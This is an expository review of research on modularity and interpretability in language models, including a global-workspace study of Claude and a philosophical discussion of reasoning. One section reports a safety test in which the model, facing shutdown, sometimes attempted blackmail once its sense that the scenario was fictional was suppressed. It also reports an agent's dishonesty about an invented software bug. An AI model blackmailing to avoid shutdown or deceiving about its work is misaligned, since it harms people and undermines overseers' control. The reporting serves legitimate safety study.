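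Removing these units left five models unable to continue "The quick brown fox". When the same number of random units was removed instead, four of the five still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models, removing the most selective units, even as few as 0.125% of the total, clearly lowered average scores on three language benchmarks, while removing random units had little effect. The language units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as human language areas do.

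These units are single coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status in the architecture. Some coordinates may also have unusually large activations, and removing those could do more damage regardless of what they represent. Random units with similarly large activations would be a stricter control.

The language units also fail the second half of the definition of a module. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. But AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without its language units cannot understand a question, so it cannot do any task posed in words.

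Another localizer compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units for general problem solving. A further one compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for theory of mind, which is reasoning about what others think. Removing the problem-solving units had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and removing the theory-of-mind units had it in only four of ten.

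In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested these two localizers on 16 models, including five that also process images. Removing the most active units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random ones. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units selected for arithmetic did more harm than removing those selected for theory of mind. A localizer measures how strongly a unit responds, which can differ greatly from how much the model's answer depends on it.

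The method has worked better within language. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues applied it to 67 features of English grammar in seven open models. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, relied on many of the same units. Interventions confirmed that the units the localizer selected support the models' performance.

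### Neurons selected by their effects

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each MLP neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference in activation between the two prompts by the gradient. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes to the difference in the answer.

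The researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The sets for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% when they were in different domains. So even tasks in the same domain relied mostly on different neurons. The researchers then disabled the top neurons for one task and tested the model on the others.

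| Domain of the disabled neurons | Drop in accuracy, same domain | Drop in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Modules should produce this pattern, and it appeared in all six models. It is compatible with the finding that a model without its language units can do nothing, because the two methods select different parts of the network. The method of Han and colleagues finds neurons that separate one answer from another, and largely misses neurons that respond the same way to both prompts. Suppose a neuron helps the model read numbers and has an activation of 6 for both "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The difference is 0, so the neuron gets a score of 0 however much the model needs it. The results therefore support specialised groups of neurons within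 a network, but not a division of the whole network into modules.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could explain some of the overlap in neurons. The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons showed only a broad division between language and everything else. This control is limited, because a model that cannot do a task has little task-specific computation to find. Direct checks of prompt similarity are more convincing, and they showed that the overlap also reflects the kind of computation.

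One explanation for the brain's specialised areas is that using few neurons at a time saves energy. Han and colleagues conclude that pressure to save energy cannot be necessary for specialisation, because language models specialise even though their training does not penalise active neurons. They suggest that specialisation instead prevents different computations from interfering with each other, though their experiments did not test this.

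### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, have separate parts by design. In each mixture layer, a router scores the small MLPs, called experts, for each token. If h is the residual stream at one position, the layer adds

Σ gᵢEᵢ(h)

where the sum covers only the few experts with the highest scores, Eᵢ(h) is an expert's output and gᵢ its weight. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey, compares this arrangement to specialised brain regions. Its main attraction for engineers is efficiency, since a model can have many more parameters without using them all on every token.

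The architecture does not determine what each expert does. Training usually includes a load-balancing penalty that discourages the router from overusing a few experts, which can hinder specialisation. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that a weaker penalty made the choice of experts depend more on the type of linguistic material, but spread the work less evenly among them. Some specialisation appeared even when the researchers stopped the router from learning, perhaps because the token representations adapted to the fixed router.

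Some models have experts that they use mainly for one language. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that steering the choice of experts in early or late layers lowered performance. The researchers attribute the drop to the language-specific work these layers do in interpreting the input and producing the output.

Experts can also be associated with steps in reasoning. In *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the router's scores identified six behaviours, including planning, about as accurately as a probe on the residual stream. Steering the associated experts shortened the models' output by a median of 30.4%, while accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points. Suppressing the planning experts was the only intervention that consistently shortened the reasoning. The output still contained plans, but these were more often to finish than to check the work again.

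An expert associated with some kind of work may not be a module for it. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed one expert that the model had chosen for a concept, such as religion or clock times, and found no reliable difference from the effect of removing a similar expert not associated with the concept. Other experts may have compensated, and the model was already 99.98% confident on clock times, which left little room for a drop.

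The router also doesn't reliably pick the experts that would do best. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) tried alternative sets of experts for the same token in four open models. The standard choice was good for tokens the model predicted confidently. For the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, some other sets of the same size did better, and the router's ranking of experts gave no useful information about which ones.

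### Experts trained for four domains

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, gave the experts their specialities in advance. They started from two open models with about a billion parameters each and made four copies of every layer, including its attention heads. The copies were to become experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Training had three stages:

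1. GPT-4o labelled each sentence in 3,055 worked examples with one of the four domains, and each expert learned from the sentences with its label.
2. The researchers froze the experts and trained a router to choose one for each token.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples without such labels.

The specialisation largely survived the third stage. The router sent most tokens to the language expert in the early layers and to the expert for the relevant domain in the later ones. Removing the logic expert caused a large drop on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. Other boundaries were less clear. For example, removing the world expert also hurt some social tasks. Removing the language expert usually reduced performance to chance on every benchmark. The logic expert therefore fits the definition of a module fairly well,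 but the language expert does not.

The researchers also trained a version in which the first stage assigned sentences to experts at random. Starting from the OLMo model, the specialised version had an average benchmark score of 38.7, compared with 37.6 for the random version and 37.7 for an ordinary version without experts. Starting from the Llama model, the scores were 36.3, 33.6 and 35.8. Specialisation thus brought a gain of a point or less over an ordinary network, and a difference that small may not carry over to larger models. A later version of the work, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), found a similar pattern of ablation effects in a model with 3 billion parameters, and claims only that the design matches or outperforms comparable models.

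### Circuits small enough to read whole

Another way to design a network that is easier to understand is to limit its connections and let training determine what its parts do. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

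To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it while every other part stayed at its average activation. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is one nonzero weight, and it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
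2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value to the last position. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

With invented numbers, the head processes the text "red fox" after an opening double mark like this:

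| Token | Detector | Type | Match with query | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | 1 | 1 | 4 | 96% |
| red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| fox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

The head outputs about 0.96, so the model closes the text with a double mark. If the opening mark were single, the type would be −1 and the output −0.96.

Removing the circuit's few nodes from the full model makes it much worse at the task, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. Whether it is also a module depends on what else its parts do. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges of its two neurons and the head's two channels, and some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

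A second circuit, which decides whether a list is nested inside another, provided a more demanding test. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two brackets in 10 tokens would give 0.2 and count as nested, but two in 40 tokens would give only 0.05 and would not. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that they may use a similar method, though they could have failed for other reasons.

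Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. Each of the three circuits they explained by hand took about a day of work, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

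*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### What a designed module can show

A designed module shows that a network can do a task with its work divided in a certain way, but not that training would produce that division without the design. In the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, people chose the four domains and GPT-4o sorted the sentences into them. Ordinary networks trained on the same data scored within about a point of the specialised ones, so good performance did not require separate experts.

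Ordinary models need much larger circuits than sparse models of similar ability do for the same tasks. They may use the same algorithms in a more tangled form, or they may use different ones, and finding a readable circuit in a sparse model does not show which.

Gao and colleagues began testing the connection by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark after an opening double one. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The quotation mark result shows that the translated change can control the ordinary model, but training had pushed the two models to match, so it is weaker evidence about how ordinary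 models work without a sparse partner.

Discovered modules provide more direct evidence about ordinary networks than designed ones do, but their boundaries depend on the search method. Researchers can test a search method on designed modules, because they know in advance what it should find. When AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the brain-imaging localizers to the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, the language localizer mostly selected units in the language expert, and the one for general problem solving mostly selected units in the logic expert. The theory-of-mind localizer failed to pick out the social expert, perhaps because it uses only ten pairs of stories. Its failure to find a module for social reasoning in many ordinary models is therefore weak evidence that they lack one.

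## The claim that language models have a global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, explains how the brain shares information between specialised processes. According to the theory, processes such as those for vision, language and movement run in parallel and largely in isolation, and people are unaware of most of what these processes do. At any moment, the brain selects a small amount of information and broadcasts it to many of them at once. The person can then talk about that information, reason with it and use it for new purposes. For example, someone walking down a street constantly adjusts their balance without being able to say how, but they can read out a shop sign they have noticed, remember it, or cross the road because of it.

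Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version of the theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long fibres amplify selected information and spread it across the cortex. One sign of this is ignition, a jump in activity to a sustained and widespread state about 250 milliseconds after a person sees something just strong enough to notice. A stimulus exactly at the threshold causes the jump on some trials and not on others. Another sign is limited capacity, so attending to one thing can keep another out of the workspace.

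Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They tested for five properties of the information that people are conscious of:

- Verbal report: the model can name the content when someone asks.
- Directed modulation: instructions can bring content in and keep it there during another task.
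- Internal reasoning: unspoken intermediate results pass through the workspace.
- Flexible generalisation: many different operations can use the same content.
- Selectivity: routine processing can proceed without the workspace.

All five concern what a system can do with information, which philosophers call access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether there is anything it is like to be the system.

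### The Jacobian lens

The researchers began with verbal report. To find activations that a model can put into words, they measured how activations affect its output. A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t changes the final layer's stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of these changes per unit of the original change. The researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

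J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all texts

Because t′ includes later positions, the average covers words the model might say later as well as the next one. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply W_U, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final stream into scores for tokens:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h))

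This Jacobian lens, or J-lens, ranks every token in the vocabulary. Each token has a direction at layer ℓ called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ.

Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from effects that occur in only a few texts. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in every text, and the score of "eight" by 0.9 in one text out of ten and not at all in the others. The averages are 0.3 and 0.09, so the lens associates the direction mainly with "spider". An older tool, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the middle layers, as if every layer used the same coordinates. It finds much of the same content as the J-lens in later layers, but mostly noise in earlier ones, where the J-lens still gives readable results.

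A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so J-lens vectors can generally add up to any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum to it. These components never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

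To swap two concepts, the researchers work out how much of each J-lens vector an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest alone. Take a stream with three dimensions, where the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3.3, 0.4, 2) contains 3 times the "spider" vector and 0.5 times the "ant" vector, with 2 left over in the third dimension. Exchanging the 3 and the 0.5 gives

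0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (2.3, 2.4, 2)

The third number, which might encode something about grammar, stays the same.

### Naming a concept and holding it in mind

In the first experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the answer changed to "Rugby". Swaps in 14 categories reliably moved the new item towards the top of the model's likely answers.

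The researchers also added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read a prompt saying that someone might have implanted a thought. The model usually named the concept when it reported what it had detected. It did not say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the vector made the word available without making the model say it immediately.

To test whether reports depend on the J-space in particular, the researchers derived representations of concepts without using the lens. They recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of the result accounted for only 6–7% of its variance. Yet swaps along this component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for equally large swaps along the remainder.

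In the test of directed modulation, the model copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" after being told to work out 3² − 2 at the same time. While it was writing "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither appeared in the output. The evidence that instructions control the J-space is weaker than this example suggests, because mentioning a concept or a sum in the prompt put it there almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about it made little difference, but describing it as irrelevant reduced its presence.

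Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens's readout. The output of a probe for the code's language, with the probe's J-space component removed, hardly changed, although it did change when the code really was Python. The instruction therefore changed what was in the J-space without making the model represent the code itself as Python.

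### Unspoken steps

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify a spider, which the prompt does not name. "Spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the new concept's answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned ending "fight" for "light" also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning".

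These results extend the earlier experiments on Dallas and on rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers used an attribution graph of the prompt to choose which features to change. In the new experiments, researchers fix the direction for each word before looking at the question.

The swap might work only because the vector for "ant" contains a little of "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model uses the concept before it has the answer.

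Arithmetic gives a clearer test, because the same number can be inserted at different steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. Swapping 42 for 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more probable, and swapping 21 for 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) more probable. If the inserted 63 had merely pushed the model towards one answer, it would not have had both effects. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

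Flexible generalisation requires one representation to serve many operations. The researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. The full test had 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. Swaps succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the lens misses.

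### What the model can do without the J-space

The first test of selectivity used passages that never named their own language. After a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the positions of the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when the passage contained a sentence in French.

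"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's presence there does not show that the model is using it. However, the swap covered only the question, so to continue the text the model may have taken the language from the passage's positions, possibly including their J-space content.

In line breaking, the information the model needs is absent from the J-space. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks from a count of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 was breaking lines at a fixed width. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not move the line break, but this is weaker evidence than the absence of numbers, because the J-space held no numbers to swap while the model was breaking lines.

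The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, sparing those for words the model was likely to say next. When they did this across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while most predictions on ordinary text were affected much less. Across 14 tasks, the model did almost as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage, but it performed well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising, analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematical problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

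Translation might seem as routine for a language model as answering multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for language models, as independent of the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition. To test whether automatic tasks bypass it, researchers would have to say beforehand which tasks need the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to do this.

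### Capacity, ignition and broadcasting

The J-space has readable content from about a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token. Between these points, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a position, but many represent aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once, and one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly the whole category was present after a few words, including animals the model had not yet read. When the list changed category, the animals soon disappeared from the J-space.

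The researchers looked for ignition by blending the input vectors of two countries in different proportions. The early layers followed the proportions fairly smoothly. From about the layer where the J-space becomes readable, activations switched sharply from one country to the other. This measurement does not depend on the lens, so it provides independent evidence of a change at that depth. Activations outside the J-space also switched, though somewhat less sharply, so ignition is not unique to the J-space.

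To test for broadcasting, the researchers measured how strongly each MLP layer responds to different directions. The middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the directions written by single neurons no more than random ones. They also identified the 1% of attention heads that best carry J-lens vectors from one position to another. Removing these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an implanted concept from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce it.

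### What the lens builds in

The J-lens is built from effects on output words, so the directions it finds will affect output words. Gurnee and colleagues accept that this makes a link with verbal report likely from the start. It may also explain some of the broadcasting. The model's final scores are, on average, sensitive to changes along a J-lens vector, and much of that influence may pass through the layers in between. We would therefore expect those layers to respond more to a J-lens vector than to a random direction. A stricter comparison would use directions that have an equally large average effect on the final layer but do not correspond to words.

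In the main control, the researchers obtained a concept's representation without the lens and then divided it. They did this in the experiment on naming and for 90 two-step questions. For the questions, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts.

| Part swapped | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer comes first |
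|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The two-step questions are the better test because the researchers swap one word ("ant") and measure another ("6"). The J-space component still has the larger effect, though it accounts for only about 10–15% of the variance. But its effect is about twice that of the remainder, compared with twelve times for naming. In the last row, the researchers kept the relevant J-space content at its original values. The fall to 6% shows that the remainder can rarely change the answer while the J-space still encodes the original concept. The remainder might contribute more when it agrees with the J-space.

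The tuned lens learns to predict a model's final output from its earlier layers. It predicts the next token better than the J-lens does, but it finds fewer of the model's unstated intermediate steps, and swaps along its directions change the answer less often. Predicting the output well is therefore not enough to reproduce the J-lens's results on reasoning.

### Assessments the model does not voice

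If a model reasons with words it is disposed to say, the lens should reveal some judgements that do not appear in its output. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model described the situation as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs, though in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. The researchers compared these runs with the intact model, so general damage from removing many directions could explain part of the rise.

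If the words a model could say shape its silent reasoning, as the workspace account holds, then training it to say different things when interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. To test this, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections in reply to questions that interrupted its tasks. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 before the training and 0.07 after.

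Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test of deception, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement. The first result strongly supports the account, because the researchers derived the training method from it and the original model served as a control for the removal.

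### What the researchers do not claim

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the architecture the theory ascribes to the brain. Loops between brain regions sustain the contents of the human workspace, whereas a forward pass goes through the layers once. Writing out intermediate steps only partly makes up for this, because each token carries much less information than the activations. The researchers also do not show that processing outside the J-space consists of isolated modules.

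With the J-space suppressed in some layers, Sonnet 4.5 still described its "stream of consciousness" fluently, but in detached, mechanical language. The same change occurred when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore supports writing about experience in general, and the effect is not evidence that the model has experiences of its own.

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it registers "blackmail" as "black". It lists concepts without showing how they are related, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. It also does not explain what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The researchers therefore do not consider it sufficient for detecting harmful plans, which a well-practised mechanism might carry out without using the J-space.

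### Outside commentary and replication

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They think a conscious machine would need to make selected information available throughout the system and to monitor itself. In their view, the J-space provides the first ability and shows early signs of the second.

One such sign is the word "damn", which appeared in the lens on 82% of trials when the researchers told the model not to think about something. It appeared on 30% of trials in the base model, the version before assistant training. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared too, so "damn" might reflect the failure to suppress it. It might also be a response to the instruction itself, and the experiment does not distinguish the two.

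Dehaene and Naccache also proposed new tests, and Anthropic's team carried out some of them. In one, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name a different country. Researchers treat deliberately avoiding an obvious response as a sign of conscious control in people. In another test, the model had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic. The arithmetic answer reached the top of the lens on 72% of trials, compared with 95% for arithmetic alone. This drop is modest, and it is unclear whether the limits of the J-space resemble those of the human workspace.

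They also note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and that its activity stops when it has nothing to process. Its workspace uses the same neurons as the rest of its processing, whereas their theory predicts that the brain's workspace uses specialised cells.

How much the findings imply about consciousness depends on which theory of consciousness one accepts. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering the workspace. Someone who rejects that premise can accept all the experiments and still deny that Claude is conscious. Dehaene and Naccache, who have a stake in the answer because they created the theory, expect some critics to treat Claude as a counterexample to it, on the grounds that Claude has a workspace but no experience.

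Anthropic published their essay with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. The other, by Neel Nanda, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has released code for replicating the work, and Neuronpedia hosts the lens for several open models.

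The easiest result to reproduce is that the lens produces readable words. The workspace claim depends more on the experiments that split a concept's representation in two, and on those where the same swap changes a model's answer but not how it continues a text. If these results did not reproduce on a small open model, it would be hard to interpret why, because Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the J-space depends on model size.

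## Whether a traced mechanism counts as perceiving, learning or reasoning

Two people can accept every experiment on how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas and still disagree about whether the model reasons. One might describe the mechanism as multiplications and thresholds, while the other says the model works out Texas and then uses it, as a person would. Each needs a further premise to conclude from the mechanism that the model does or doesn't reason, and more tracing alone will not supply it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls people who reject all mental descriptions of language models deflationists, and people who accept at least some of them inflationists.

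### Wholes made of pattern matchers

A common deflationary argument has three premises:

1. Every component of the network only matches patterns.
2. A system made only of pattern matchers only matches patterns.
3. Matching patterns is not reasoning.

If all three are true, the network does not reason.

The claim about components is fairly accurate. A neuron's activation is high when its inputs resemble its incoming weights, and an attention head compares a query with keys. The step from the parts to the whole is much weaker. Assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts is the fallacy of composition. A wall of light bricks, for example, can be heavy. About 40 logic gates wired together can add any two numbers from 0 to 255, though no single gate can. People likewise understand sentences, though no single brain cell does.

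A deflationist could widen "matching patterns" to cover anything that a system of pattern matchers does. The second premise is then true by definition, but the third becomes doubtful, because someone who infers "q" from "p" and "if p then q" has also matched sentences to a pattern. Groups of attention heads in Llama3-70B apply the rule ABA to arbitrary words, and if that is only pattern matching, then much of formal logic is only pattern matching too.

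A related claim is that a language model "just" predicts the next token. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Grzankowski and colleagues ask why anyone who accepts this reduction should stop there rather than call the model a number cruncher. They add that such a description makes a mental one unnecessary only if the two compete and the simpler one is the better explanation. Often they do not compete. For example, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a case of next-token prediction and a logic problem. The simpler description also fits every possible output equally well, so it does not predict which problems a model will solve. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the two kinds of explanation plausibly do compete over consciousness, because training on human descriptions of experience can explain why a model produces such descriptions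 even if it has no experiences.

### Failures to generalise

A stronger deflationary argument rests on how the model performs, whatever its parts do. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed reliably at the tasks for which that capacity is enough, so a failure at one of them should make us less confident that it has the capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues give the analogy of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

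How much a failure should lower our confidence that a model has an ability depends on what else could explain the failure. Suppose we are 60% confident that a model can count, and it miscounts the r's in "strawberry". If a model that can count would make this error 20% of the time, and one that cannot would make it 60% of the time, our confidence should fall to 33%. But language models receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. If that makes the error 90% likely for a model that can count and 95% likely for one that cannot, our confidence should fall only to 59%.

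Linguists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. People make predictable errors even on tasks they are able to do. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, language models gave this answer even to versions in which the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both people and models, a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly. The comparison shows that isolated errors are weak evidence that models cannot reason, though it does not show that they do.

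Success on a test problem is also hard to interpret. If the problem differs from the training data only in its characters' names, a model may solve it from memory. Nobody has settled how different a problem must be to test reasoning, and people also do better when the wording is familiar.

A traced mechanism can help here because it may show why a model failed. If a model fails a two-step question because it finishes the first step too late, it has both pieces of knowledge, and the failure is one of performance. By contrast, the sparse transformer that detected nested lists by averaging failed on long lists because of the method itself. Those failures count against the claim that it tracks nesting, and its successes on short lists do little to support that claim.

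### How much organisation must be shared

The main argument for attributing a human capacity to a network has two premises:

1. The network shares the functional organisation of the human capacity.
2. Anything with that organisation has the capacity.

The second premise comes from functionalism, which Block defines in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) as the view that mental states can be defined by their causal roles. A state's causal role consists of its causes and effects.

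The difficulty with the first premise is choosing how much detail to include when describing the organisation. Here are four descriptions of what a person does when naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

| Description | What fits it |
|---|---|
| Gives the right answer | A card with "Austin" written on it |
| Computes an intermediate result and uses it | Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a spreadsheet that looks up the state and then its capital |
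| Can use the same result for many kinds of question | Claude models in some tests, and a larger spreadsheet |
| Has the same delays, limits and errors as a person | People, but probably no current language model |

A description of learning or reasoning can require so much that the network doesn't fit it, or so little that it also covers many things that nobody thinks can learn or reason. For example, a prompt's effect can be described as a change in the network's weights, but this is true even of networks with random weights, so fitting that description isn't enough to count as learning.

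Grzankowski and colleagues find the same problem with belief. People usually feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs. A theory that makes this discomfort part of belief may exclude every language model, while one that requires only simple assertions or context-dependent choices may include chess computers. One reasonable test is whether attributing the capacity predicts anything new, which it clearly doesn't for the card or the small spreadsheet. If a model passes a story test because it can reason about other people's beliefs, it should also pass quite different tests of that ability.

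Whether a mechanism counts as learning also depends on how the word is defined. An induction head lets a model use earlier text to predict later text better, which counts as learning unless the definition requires the improvement to outlast the prompt.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the premise that the right organisation is enough for understanding. He rejected "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains human understanding. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses programs as tools for studying the mind.

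John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

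According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He argued that the whole system would then be inside the man, who still would not understand Chinese.

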